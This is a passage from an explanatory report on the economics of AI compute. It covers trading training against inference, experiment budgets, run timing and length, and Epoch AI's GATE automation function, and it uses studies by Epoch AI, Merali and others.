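Ege Erdil proved the same result in 2024 in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. In one of his examples, a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. At m = 1, it could use 10 for each and get the same performance with a total of 20 units instead of 101. Smaller mistakes waste much less compute. At m = 2, an equal split uses only about 6% more than the best one. A ten-to-one split would be right only if m were around 10 or 0.1.

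Erdil wanted to explain why OpenAI seemed to be using similar amounts of compute for training and inference. Altman had said that OpenAI generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models at the time trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and each training token takes about three times as much compute as a token of output, so training a model took about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens. One would expect the two amounts to be similar if m is near 1.

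### Evidence on the exchange rate

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson compared several ways of trading training for inference in a 2023 study, and Epoch AI reproduces their results. The table shows the widest range, in orders of magnitude, over which they found each technique to work. Dividing the inference range by the training range gives an average value of m.

| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute | Implied m |
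|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Pruning (removing parameters that contribute little) | about 1 | about 1 | 1 |
| Searching through possible moves in a game | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Repeated sampling, when checking answers is expensive | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Repeated sampling, when checking answers is cheap | 3 | 6 | 2 |

Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that each technique saves about one order of magnitude of training or inference compute but requires somewhat more than one extra order of magnitude of the other. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* similarly estimates that ten times more inference is worth between half and one order of magnitude of initial training, so m lies between 1 and 2. This estimate relies on Villalobos and Atkinson and one earlier study, so it is not independent support.

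Under the Chinchilla formula, training a smaller model on more text can save compute overall, but only up to a point. Compared with the model that has the lowest loss for its training compute, a model half the size needs 2.4 times as much text and 21% more training compute to reach the same loss, but it takes half as much compute to run. It uses less compute in total once it processes more than about 1.25 times as many tokens in use as the larger model was trained on. A model a quarter of the size needs 2.9 times the training compute, and one less than a tenth of the size can never match the larger model's loss, however much text it trains on. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, far more than is optimal under the Chinchilla rule, which makes sense for models that many people will run.

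Most of this evidence predates reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models in one group needed 1.6 million tokens of inference, while models with ten times the training compute needed 111,300, about 14 times fewer. This makes m about 1.2 when inference is measured in tokens.

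But a larger model uses more compute per token. If the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute, the better-trained model uses about 3.2 times as much per token. The weaker model then needs only 4.5 times as much inference compute, and m falls to about 0.7.

OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, also imply that m is below 1. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on a mathematics exam from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in inference raised it from about 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase in inference raised accuracy by nearly as much as two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning, which gives m ≈ 0.55 for that part of training. If these results are typical, developers should now spend more on inference than on training. But they come from a few models and two tests, so an equal split is still a reasonable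 guess.

The rule needs the exchange rate to hold only near the developer's current choice, but it can fail even there. Epoch AI finds that the trade works only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. For searching through moves, that range shrinks almost to nothing as a game-playing program approaches perfect play. Inference could also dominate the costs of a developer that has already used every known way to make it cheaper, and more training would not help. The developer also has to choose T before it knows how many customers it will have. *GATE* models a version of the same choice, how to divide the world's compute between training and inference.

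### Experiments as a third use

Much of what companies count as training is research. Before the final run, which produces the model a company releases, researchers test ideas at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models that nobody outside the company will use. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the cost of final runs at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, that had published their accounts to list on the stock exchange. The table combines their estimates with Epoch AI's figures on inference spending. The final-run shares for MiniMax and Z.ai cover twelve months, while their other figures cover nine and six months respectively.

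| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D per dollar of inference | Final runs as a share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | $2.80 | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $1.50 | unknown |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $3.70 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $20 | 12.3% |

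These estimates are rough. Epoch AI calculated the cost of GPT-4.5's run from ranges for the number of chips, the length of the run and the price of a chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives about $1.2 billion. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model and would be about 12% without it. Final runs also account for a larger share of FLOP than of the spending measured here, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Even so, only a very large error would make final runs the main expense at any of the three companies.

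Whether these companies follow the T = mI rule depends on what counts as training. In 2024, OpenAI's final training runs cost about a quarter as much as its inference, but its whole R&D budget was nearly three times its inference spending. Part of that budget paid for models that customers would use in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI's compute spending rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. If inference spending grew in proportion, the $5 billion of R&D in 2024 supported about $4.3 billion of inference a year later, which is close to an equal split.

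The capability formula can include experiments because they raise algorithmic efficiency. If 1% more compute for experiments raises efficiency by λ%, then by the same reasoning as before, a developer should spend λ times as much on experiments as on the final run. OpenAI's 2024 budget would be optimal if λ were about 9, which is implausibly high if each discovery helps only one run.

But a discovery also makes later runs more efficient. If it applies to three yearly runs, each costing 3.5 times as much as the one before, it is worth about 17 times as much as a discovery that helps only the first. A λ of about 0.6 is then enough to justify OpenAI's budget. The required λ is higher if rivals would soon have published the same discovery.

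Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because they can copy what has worked for others. Denain and Wu found this pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, and three companies are too few to tell whether it holds generally. The question matters for a leading company's investment because a follower that can skip the experiments can build a similar model for a fraction of the cost.

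### Why the largest run can stop growing

Training runs of constant size still produce better models if algorithms improve. With a sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, a run of 10^26 FLOP this year provides as much effective compute as a run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP with last year's methods. A developer can therefore keep its runs the same size and spend the growth in its budget on serving customers and on experiments.

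Anthropic appears to have done roughly this. In December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss and disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year used under 10^26 FLOP of training compute (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models used considerably less. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. The largest models may still have used more than 10^26 FLOP, because Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models.

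At 10^18 FLOP per dollar, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $110 million a day, so the run would use about one day's spending. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so the cost could be several times higher, but even ten days' spending is under 3% of a year's. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

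If m and λ were constant, final runs, experiments and inference would each get a fixed share of the budget and grow together. Final runs can fall behind only if these exchange rates change, and reasoning models seem to have changed them. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new reinforcement learning methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the initial training. In its example, the new methods cut spending on initial training from $200 million to $20 million, while spending on later training stays at $2 million. Making the new methods work required many experiments, which offset some of the saving.

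Epoch AI expected this pause in the growth of training runs to be short. Reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of training compute, and by one estimate developers could increase it tenfold every four months. At that pace it would soon use as much compute as the initial training, and further increases would then make the whole run noticeably larger. Anthropic's figures suggest that the pause lasted longer for most of its models.

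### When to train

Progress also gives a developer a reason to wait. Suppose a model would cost K to train today and bring in a benefit of b a year for as long as anyone can foresee. The cost of training the same model falls at a continuous rate g, and the interest rate is r. Waiting a short time, dt, loses b·dt of benefit. It saves gK·dt because training gets cheaper and rK·dt because the developer keeps earning interest on the money. The developer should therefore train once

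b ≥ (r + g)·K

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, which is somewhat above earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. If hardware efficiency also grows 1.37-fold a year, the cost of the same model falls by a factor of 8.2 each year, so g = ln(8.2) ≈ 2.1. With r = 0.1, the developer should wait until the yearly benefit is about 2.2 times the current cost.

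That is much stricter than requiring the model to make a profit. At an interest rate of 10%, a permanent benefit needs to be worth only a tenth of the training cost each year for the model to break even. The last column of the table shows how long a developer should wait before training a model that would only just break even today.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly benefit needed, as a multiple of cost | Time to earn back the cost | Wait for a model that only breaks even today |
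|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4 | 29 months | 4.5 years |
| 3-fold | 1.5 | 8 months | 23 months |
| 6-fold | 2.2 | 5 months | 18 months |
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 4 months | 15 months |

The right value of g also depends on the size of the run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes how the transformer, the design behind current language models, replaced the older LSTM design in 2017 and 2018, and how its advantage grows with scale. A developer planning a small run would therefore have gained less by waiting for the transformer than one planning a large run. Waiting also helps only if somebody else keeps funding the research, because g would fall if every developer waited.

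Competition also weakens the case for waiting, because the benefit of a fixed level of capability does not last. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* uses a ninefold yearly fall in the price of inference at a given level of performance, the slowest rate in the study it draws on. If the developer's revenue from that level of performance fell equally fast, it would fall slightly faster than the cost of training, so the developer should train now or not at all. Training now would be profitable only if yearly revenue started at about 2.3 times the cost of training, almost the same threshold as before. In practice, revenue falls more slowly than price because cheaper AI attracts more use.

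For a frontier developer, waiting also means letting a rival release first. The waiting rule better suits developers for whom being first matters little, such as a company training a specialised model for its own use.

### How long a run should last

The same trade-off limits the length of a single run. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, considered a developer with a fixed budget who wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Chips bought early can run for longer, while a later start allows better chips and methods. If the run lasts L years, starting slightly later loses running time at a rate of 1/L and gains efficiency at a rate of g. These balance when

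L = 1/g

With hardware progress alone, at the rate the team estimated in 2022, the best length for a training run was about 3.6 years. Adding progress in algorithms reduced it to 1.2 years, because a developer largely fixes its methods when a run starts. A growing budget gave the developer another reason to wait before starting, which reduced the best length to 6.5 months. That reason is weaker if the developer can add new chips during the run, and an analysis the team added in May 2026 puts the best length in that case at 10.2 months.

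Epoch AI has since updated the calculation, assuming that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year and hardware efficiency 1.35-fold. This limits training runs to 8.6 months (range 6.1 to 14.2). At the sixfold rate for algorithmic efficiency, the limit would be just under 6 months. Frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, so Epoch AI expects them to reach the limit around May 2027, though it could happen anytime from August 2025 to September 2029. If training compute is growing fivefold a year and runs stop getting longer, growth falls to about 3.6-fold unless developers add chips faster.

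The calculation assumes that the developer buys its chips. A developer who can rent any number of chips for any length of time should wait until just before the deadline and then train very briefly on a huge number of them. But OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts, so it has largely committed to its chips before it plans a run. For a developer with a fixed stock of chips, only better algorithms are worth waiting for. The best length for a training run is then about 11 months if algorithmic progress is threefold and under 7 months if it is sixfold.

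This limit is soft, because a run twice the best length ends with 74% as much effective compute as the best run, and a run half the best length ends with 82%. Developers can therefore choose a length for other reasons, such as a competitor's release date or the risk that chips fail, and lose little effective compute. That may explain why *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* finds that the lengths of past runs are consistent with all but the shortest of the proposed limits, but that the data do not support the model of how developers choose run lengths.

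### Whether a big spender keeps its lead

If training a given model gets cheaper so quickly, a developer with little money can eventually train what only the richest could afford before. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* models how far behind such a developer would be. Two developers start with $1,000 each, which buys about 10^20 FLOP. One always spends $1,000, while the other's spending grows 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit equally from better hardware, which improves 1.4-fold a year, and better algorithms, which improve 2.8-fold. Each model's loss depends on its effective compute, C:

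L = 1.7 + 1070·C^(−0.155)

The gap in loss widens at first and then narrows. It peaks at 0.20 after about 3.3 years, when the big spender is paying about 70 times as much as the small one. After ten years the gap is only 0.09, even though the big spender pays about $340 million for a run and the small one still pays $1,000. With a much smaller exponent, 0.057, from scaling research that predates Chinchilla, the gap would take about a decade to peak. The spending trend can't continue indefinitely, because after twenty years a single run would cost about $110 trillion, roughly the world's annual output.

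A user who only wants to run a model catches up faster. If inference for a given performance gets nine times cheaper each year, the same budget per token can run a model nine times larger a year later. Under Chinchilla's rule, a model ten times larger takes a hundred times the training compute, so a small drop in inference costs gives access to a much better model.

The evidence for convergence is mixed. The paper compared the best available model with the best model that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, using scores on MMLU-Pro, and found that the gap had narrowed quickly. When it compared models by number of parameters, the gap seemed constant or growing. Epoch AI finds that open models that run on a personal computer usually match frontier capabilities in less than a year. All these comparisons use tests with a maximum score, on which a weaker model eventually catches up even if the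 leader keeps improving.

The gap in value between the two developers may not shrink even though the gap in loss does. Both developers' avoidable losses approach zero, so the difference between them has to shrink, but their ratio keeps growing. The small spender's avoidable loss is about twice the big spender's after 3.3 years and seven times after ten.

In Hao and Merrill's model, quality is the inverse of the avoidable loss, and customers' willingness to pay depends on the demand curvature, γ. At γ = 1, the gap in willingness to pay is proportional to the gap in loss, so it eventually shrinks, as *Meek Models* predicts. It also eventually shrinks at any other γ above zero. At γ = 0, the gap grows by the same amount each year, and if γ is negative, it grows exponentially. The same two training runs can therefore give a big spender a lasting commercial lead or almost none, depending on γ.

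Loss is also an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict. Few tokens in ordinary text require a calculation, so a model that has learned arithmetic may have only a slightly lower loss than one that hasn't, but a customer who needs correct sums would pay much more for it. Small advantages can also add up over a long text. By the paper's formula, an ideal observer who knew each model's predictions would need only about 220 tokens to tell which model was better if their losses differed by 0.012, the gap the paper projects after twenty years.

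Similarly, in the paper's model, the big spender keeps its advantage for longer when a task requires several correct answers in a row. In a contest between AI systems, such as trading or cyberattack and defence, being slightly better can be enough to win most of the time.

The paper expresses the least confidence about models that learn from reinforcement learning or their own output, since those models no longer just imitate a fixed body of human text. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how well they write programs or solve scientific problems, which are tasks many of the highest-paying customers want done.

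## How the models turn compute into automated work

A language model's loss gives little information about which jobs it can do. Models of the whole economy therefore leave out the loss and assume an automation function, which directly links effective compute to the share of work tasks that AI can do. Two parameters set this function in GATE, and Epoch AI counts both among the four that matter most to GATE's results.

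### GATE's automation function

*GATE* arranges all the work in the economy on a line, from task 0, the easiest to automate, to task 1, the hardest. The function f gives the share of the line that AI can do with effective compute C. With logarithms to base 10, it has three pieces:

f(C) = f₀, if C is at most T/10^Δ

f(C) = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · [log C − log(T/10^Δ)]/Δ, if C is between T/10^Δ and T

f(C) = 1, if C is above T

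Here f₀ is the share of tasks that AI can do at the start of 2025, about 10%. T is now the effective compute needed for full automation, 10^36.5 FLOP by default. Δ is the FLOP gap, the number of orders of magnitude between the start of broad automation and full automation.

Epoch AI sets Δ as a fraction of the gap, in orders of magnitude, between the largest training run and T. At the start of 2025, the largest run used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10^25.7, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude below T. The default fraction is 0.55, so Δ is about 5.9. The automated share therefore stays at 10% until effective compute reaches 10^30.6. Each further order of magnitude automates another 0.9/5.9, or about 15%, of all tasks.

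C is larger than the compute used in the training run because GATE also counts extra inference towards it. An AI model can use up to 100,000 times as much inference on a task. In GATE, two orders of magnitude of inference are equivalent to one of training (m = 2), so the maximum is equivalent to 2.5 extra orders of magnitude of training.

| Effective compute, including inference | Training run needed at maximum inference | Share of tasks AI can do |
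|---|---|---|
| 10^30.6 | 10^28.1 | 10% |
| 10^32 | 10^29.5 | 32% |
| 10^33 | 10^30.5 | 47% |
| 10^34 | 10^31.5 | 62% |
| 10^35 | 10^32.5 | 77% |
| 10^36.5 | 10^34 | 100% |

Broad automation therefore begins with a training run about 230 times the size of the largest in early 2025. Without the inference adjustment, it would take a run 70,000 times as large.

Automating each further 15% of tasks takes ten times as much compute as the 15% before. In GATE, the later tasks are worth more, because the tasks that AI can't do limit output. If value were instead proportional to the share of tasks automated, it would grow with the logarithm of compute, and optimal spending on compute would not depend on its price.

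Under this function, a larger training run adds nothing once AI can do every task, so the model's spending on training compute falls to zero. Epoch AI acknowledges that in reality there may be valuable tasks that no human can do, so training could remain worthwhile. GATE also does not specify which tasks are automated first. The tasks include physical work, but the model has no robots and no separate obstacles for physical tasks.

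### Digital workers

AI may be able to do a task and still do very little of it, because running the AI takes compute too. GATE measures this with digital workers. One digital worker on a task is enough computation to do as much of it in a year as one person would. For task i, the minimum is

10^(15 + 9i) FLOP a year

The number of digital workers on a task is the compute allocated to it divided by this cost. Epoch AI puts the compute available for running AI at 10^28 FLOP a year as of the start of 2025. The third column of the table shows how many workers that compute would supply if all of it went to tasks of one difficulty. The last column uses GATE's starting price for hardware, a dollar for each 10^18 FLOP of yearly capacity.

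| Task | FLOP a year per worker | Workers from the 2025 stock | Chips needed per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10^15.9 | 1.3 trillion | less than a cent |
| 0.5 | 10^19.5 | about 300 million | $32 |
| 0.9 | 10^23.1 | 79,000 | $126,000 |
| 1 | 10^24 | 10,000 | $1 million |

If the world's 3.6 billion or so human workers were spread evenly along the line, matching them with digital workers at every point would take about 1.7 × 10^32 FLOP a year, or 17,000 times the 2025 stock. The hardest tenth of tasks would use 87% of that compute.

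These are the minimum amounts of inference compute, and they apply only if the training run was large enough for the task. If the run is too small by some factor, the inference compute needed rises by the square of that factor. Task 0.5, for example, needs a training run of 10^33.2 in effective compute to reach the minimum. The smallest run that can do the task is 10^30.7, and it needs 100,000 times the minimum inference compute. The 2025 stock would then supply about 3,000 workers instead of 300 million. Each tenfold increase in the training run cuts the inference compute needed by a factor of 100, until the run reaches 10^33.2. A larger run therefore brings new tasks within reach and reduces the inference compute needed for the most recently automated ones.

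The first digital worker for the hardest task would need 10^29 FLOP a year, ten times the 2025 stock. Full automation in GATE's sense could therefore arrive well before AI replaces many people at the hardest work.

### Where the numbers come from

The figure of 10^36.5 comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who used "biological anchors" to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI. The anchors are quantities of computation in nature, such as the amount a human brain performs or the amount evolution needed to produce one. Epoch AI uses a rough central value and allows a range from 10^33 to 10^41, a factor of 100 million, based on Cotra's distribution.

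One of the low anchors, the computation a human brain performs in its first 30 years, has already proved too low with current algorithms. It comes to about 10^24 FLOP, on the estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP a second. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest run in Epoch AI's calibration, used about 50 times as much and fell far short of automating all work. That result doesn't show whether full automation would take 10^30 FLOP or 10^40.

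The central value also has the wrong base year. Cotra's estimate assumed 2020 algorithms, but GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025. Five years of algorithmic progress should have lowered the requirement by 1.2 orders of magnitude at GATE's starting rate of 70% a year, or by 2.4 if efficiency triples each year.

The evidence for the FLOP gap is even weaker. Epoch AI noted that several studies predicted substantial automation within a decade, and assumed that compute would grow by five orders of magnitude over that decade. This puts the start of broad automation near 10^30.5 FLOP, which gives the fraction of 0.55. But five orders of magnitude in a decade is only about threefold growth a year. Epoch AI estimates elsewhere that training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year and gains five orders of magnitude in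 a little over four years. After a decade at that pace, it would be above 10^37 FLOP, more than full automation requires in GATE. The ten-year forecast and the 10^30.5 threshold can't both be right unless growth slows a great deal.

With 15-fold growth from the start of 2025 and maximum inference, broad automation would begin around the start of 2027. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models used under 10^26 FLOP suggests a somewhat later date. Two years of algorithmic progress would make such a run equivalent to at most 10^27 FLOP in 2025 terms if efficiency grows threefold a year, or 4 × 10^27 if it grows sixfold. That is still 3 to 13 times too small for broad automation to begin, though the largest runs may be closer.

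GATE also treats the whole world's training compute as one continuous run. Epoch AI defends this by arguing that a handful of runs at large companies already use most of that compute. Denain and Wu later estimated that final runs used only 10% to 23% of research compute at the companies they studied. If the same is true worldwide, GATE overstates the size of the best model by a factor of four to ten. On the sloping part of the function, that would raise its estimate of automation by 10 to 15 percentage points.

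Epoch AI chose GATE's starting share of 10% to make the model's initial spending on running AI match actual spending as a share of world output, not by measuring automation. Based on how people use AI at work, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in mid-2026 AI affected tasks making up about 14% of work, and that people used AI for about 10% of the instances of those tasks. GATE's 10% is thus a reasonable figure for the share of work made up of tasks that AI can help with, but AI was involved in only about 1.4% of work (10% of 14%).

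Epoch AI based the compute needed to run automated tasks on estimates for the easiest and hardest tasks. For the easiest, it used an early program for reading printed characters, which needed about a million FLOP per character. At 20 characters a second, that is 6 × 10^14 FLOP a year, which Epoch AI rounded up to 10^15. For the hardest, it took the brain's estimated 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year and raised it to 10^24, because the brain is very efficient. Both estimates are uncertain by a factor of 100 in either direction.

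The compute budget for tasks in the middle of the scale now looks too small for language models. A model with a trillion parameters uses 2 trillion FLOP per token, so the budget for task 0.5 covers about 43,000 tokens a day, roughly the length of a 100-page report. An AI agent that searches through documents or a large program can read that much in a single session. A smaller model could process more tokens within the budget, but GATE assumes that every automated task runs on the frontier model. For the hardest task, the budget is about 1.4 billion tokens a day, which seems generous.

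GATE's 2025 compute stock of 10^28 FLOP a year is probably too low. Epoch AI cites two estimates of the world's computing capacity, 10^29 and 3 × 10^29 FLOP a year, and reduces them to 10^28 because AI could not use all of that capacity. But at GATE's hardware price, 10^28 FLOP a year requires only $10 billion worth of chips, while the model starts with $200 billion a year of spending on compute. A larger stock would raise all the worker numbers in proportion.

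### Other conversions

The idea of a FLOP gap comes from *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023). Davidson asks how long it would take to get from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. In a summary of the report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's best guess for the gap is that the more capable AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train. The model interpolates between the two, so each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 20% of cognitive tasks on average.

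In GATE, covering the same range takes 5.3 orders of magnitude more compute, or about 190,000 times as much, but its tasks include physical work. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the report, Davidson predicted that the transition would take about three years. That speed is partly due to AI's contribution to AI research.

Both models assume that task difficulty has an upper limit. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examine what happens without one. They rank tasks by the compute a machine needs to perform them, and assume that the frontier of what machines can do advances exponentially. The pace of automation then depends on how tasks are distributed by difficulty.

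In their bounded case, the automated share rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute until it reaches 100%, as in the sloping part of GATE's function. In their unbounded case, difficulty follows a Pareto distribution, which has an endless tail of ever harder tasks. If I is the frontier, the share of tasks beyond it is

1 − f = I^(−λ)

Korinek and Suh model a case in which each tenfold increase in compute automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks, so some tasks always remain. They set the rate at 1% of remaining tasks a year, which means the fraction automated by a tenfold increase depends on how fast compute grows. It is 6.4% if compute doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, and less than 1% if compute grows 15-fold a year.

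The two assumptions lead to very different economies. In the unbounded simulation, output grows about 2% a year and wages rise with it, much as they have for the past century. In the two bounded simulations, AI reaches full automation after 20 years and 5 years. Growth eventually reaches 18% a year, but wages collapse before full automation. A fourth simulation combines a burst of automation with a long tail of hard tasks. Wages collapse, then recover once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the distribution of task complexity as the main difference between the scenarios.

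One argument for a limit on the compute a task can require is that the human brain has finite computing power, so no task that people do can require an infinite amount. There may still be a tail of tasks that no amount of compute would automate, partly because a society might keep human judges, priests or lawmakers even if machines could replace them. Such a tail would limit the return on scaling just as a technical barrier would.

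The two curves would be hard to tell apart from early data. If a Pareto curve starts from the same point as GATE's function with the same slope, it gives an automated share of 24% instead of 25% after one order of magnitude, but 67% instead of 100% at 10^36.5. An investor who saw automation proceed exactly as GATE predicts for a year or two would still not know whether 10^36.5 would be enough to automate the last third of the economy.

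Korinek and Suh also show that automation adds little to output without the capital to use it. In one example with equal amounts of labour and capital, full automation only doubles output. With ten times as much capital, and tasks that substitute for each other less easily, output rises elevenfold. GATE applies the same constraint to its digital workers, measured in FLOP.

*AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that one training run serves every task. Its model includes a fixed cost for each task, such as the cost of training or fine-tuning a model to do it. Suppose this costs $1 million and the resulting system saves $10 for each hour of work it replaces. Automation then pays only if the task takes up more than 100,000 hours of work, however capable the AI is. The paper applies this idea to computer vision, using a fine-tuning experiment to estimate how training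 and inference costs depend on the accuracy required. Fixed costs would leave many small, specialised tasks to people even after AI became capable of doing them. General-purpose models that need little adaptation would weaken this effect.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues leave compute out of their model. They assume that the share of work AI can affect and how widely people use it both follow S-shaped paths over time, up to a maximum of all cognitive work, which they put at 62% of total work. In their most extreme scenario, AI can affect half of all work by 2030 and people use it in 60% of the cases where it could help, so AI is involved in 30% of work. They attach no probability to this scenario. They avoid having to guess how many FLOP automation requires, but investors can't use the model to estimate what they would gain from ten times more compute.

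### Test scores and their ceiling

Test scores are easier to measure than automation. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* finds gains of one or two points on MMLU-Pro for each tenfold increase in compute. It also fits an S-shaped curve through the scores of two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. The curve reaches 90% at 10^25 FLOP and levels off near 95%.

The estimate is fragile. The paper also puts the gain per tenfold increase in compute at about 12 points at 10^25 FLOP, 3 points at 10^26 and less than 1 point beyond 10^27, so "one or two points" holds only over part of the range. Gains shrinking at that rate from 12 points would total more than 9 points, but the curve is only 5 points below its ceiling. The compute figures are also rough. The paper lists Llama 3 70B at about 10^24 FLOP, but 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens imply about 6 × 10^24.

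Better data would still show the score flattening, because a model that scores 90% can gain at most 10 more points, however much compute its developer adds. The gain per order of magnitude of compute must therefore eventually approach zero, even if the model's underlying ability keeps improving at a constant rate.

For example, suppose each tenfold increase in compute triples the odds of a correct answer. A model that starts at 50% then goes to 75%, 90%, 96.4% and 98.8%. The gains shrink from 25 percentage points to 15, 6.4 and 2.4, although the odds triple each time.

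The last step adds only 2.4 points to the score, but it removes two thirds of the remaining errors. If a company can stop checking every answer once errors fall below 2%, those points could be worth more than all the earlier ones combined. A flattening score is therefore not evidence that scaling has stopped paying.

### Experiments with professionals

Merali's two experiments avoid this problem by measuring time and pay. They compared professionals using AI models trained with different amounts of compute. Both began with a practice task, and experienced professionals graded the results out of seven.

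For the first experiment, Merali recruited 300 translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated six short texts, the first without AI as a test of skill, and earned a bonus for each translation that scored at least six. In the second experiment, consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as revising a report, analysing a statistical test or making a project chart. They earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if it scored at least five. The screening survey rejected about 90% of applicants.

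| | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 300 | over 500 |
| Typical time without AI | 10 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Effect of having any AI model | 31% less time | 81% higher base pay per minute |
| Time saved from ten times the training compute | 12.3% (p = 0.001) | about 6% (p ≈ 0.31) |
| Change in grade from ten times the compute | up 0.25 points | none on analysis and writing tasks |

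A p-value of 0.31 means that if compute made no difference, an effect at least this large would appear about 31% of the time. The result for translators is much firmer, but its size depends on the method. The 12.3% comes from a regression on seconds, and a regression on the logarithms of the same data gives about 9%. The models in that experiment covered only about a hundredfold range of training compute.

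Scaling helped weaker translators most. A tenfold increase in compute cut task time by 21.1% for those who had been slow on the test without AI, and by 4.9% for those who had been fast. This suggests that scaling is less valuable to more skilled users, at least while people do the work with AI's help.

The second experiment estimates the effect of overall progress more precisely. Merali found that each year of model progress cut the time professionals took by 8%. Training compute grew about sixfold a year over the period, which accounts for 4.8 percentage points of that reduction, based on the estimate above. Merali attributes the remaining 3.5 points to better algorithms. This split is only as reliable as the compute estimate, so the true split could be very different.

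The time saved also depended on the kind of task. Each year of AI progress saved 10.7% of the time on analysis and writing, but only 4.8% on tasks that required several steps with other software, and the second estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, points out that the chat-only interface probably held the models back on such multi-step tasks, and that people recruited online may not represent the best professionals.

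On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI scored 3.5 on average. Working alone, the weaker AI models scored about the same, while the best scored over 6. All of this progress came from training runs far below 10^28 FLOP, where GATE's automation function is flat. Half-hour tasks with clear instructions are only a small part of most jobs, so these scores don't show that AI had automated the jobs, but they do suggest that the gains from scaling start earlier and more gradually than GATE assumes.

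Merali then uses a formula from the economist Daron Acemoglu to convert the results into growth for the whole economy. The formula multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%), the productivity gain on each (175%) and labour's share of costs (57%), which gives a 20% increase in US productivity over a decade. To get the 175%, Merali starts with the 81% gain and assumes that tasks take 8% less time each year for five years. Unlike GATE, this calculation keeps the set of exposed tasks fixed, and scaling only makes people faster at them.

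The 20% is probably too high on these assumptions, because it uses a 175% productivity gain where Acemoglu's formula requires the share of labour costs saved, which can't exceed 100%. A worker who becomes 175% more productive needs 64% less time for the same work, and with that figure the formula gives about 7%. Merali's earlier paper also used a productivity gain, the translators' 61%, and got 6.9%. The corresponding cost saving is 38%, which gives 4.3%.

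Merali has registered a wider design that lists sixteen AI models and adds solicitors and software engineers to the groups studied in the 2025 paper. Software engineers would be especially informative because they already delegate long tasks to AI agents. An experiment that let the models use tools and work for days without human help would come much closer to measuring what the automation function is supposed to represent.

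## Investment across a whole economy: the GATE model

An automation function links effective compute to the share of tasks AI can do, but it doesn't determine how much compute is worth buying. GATE, which Epoch AI released in March 2025, determines this by adding a model of the world economy. A social planner decides each year how to use everything the world produces, knowing how much automation each amount of compute will bring. *GATE* uses a planner partly to avoid assumptions about how AI companies will compete and what prices they will charge.

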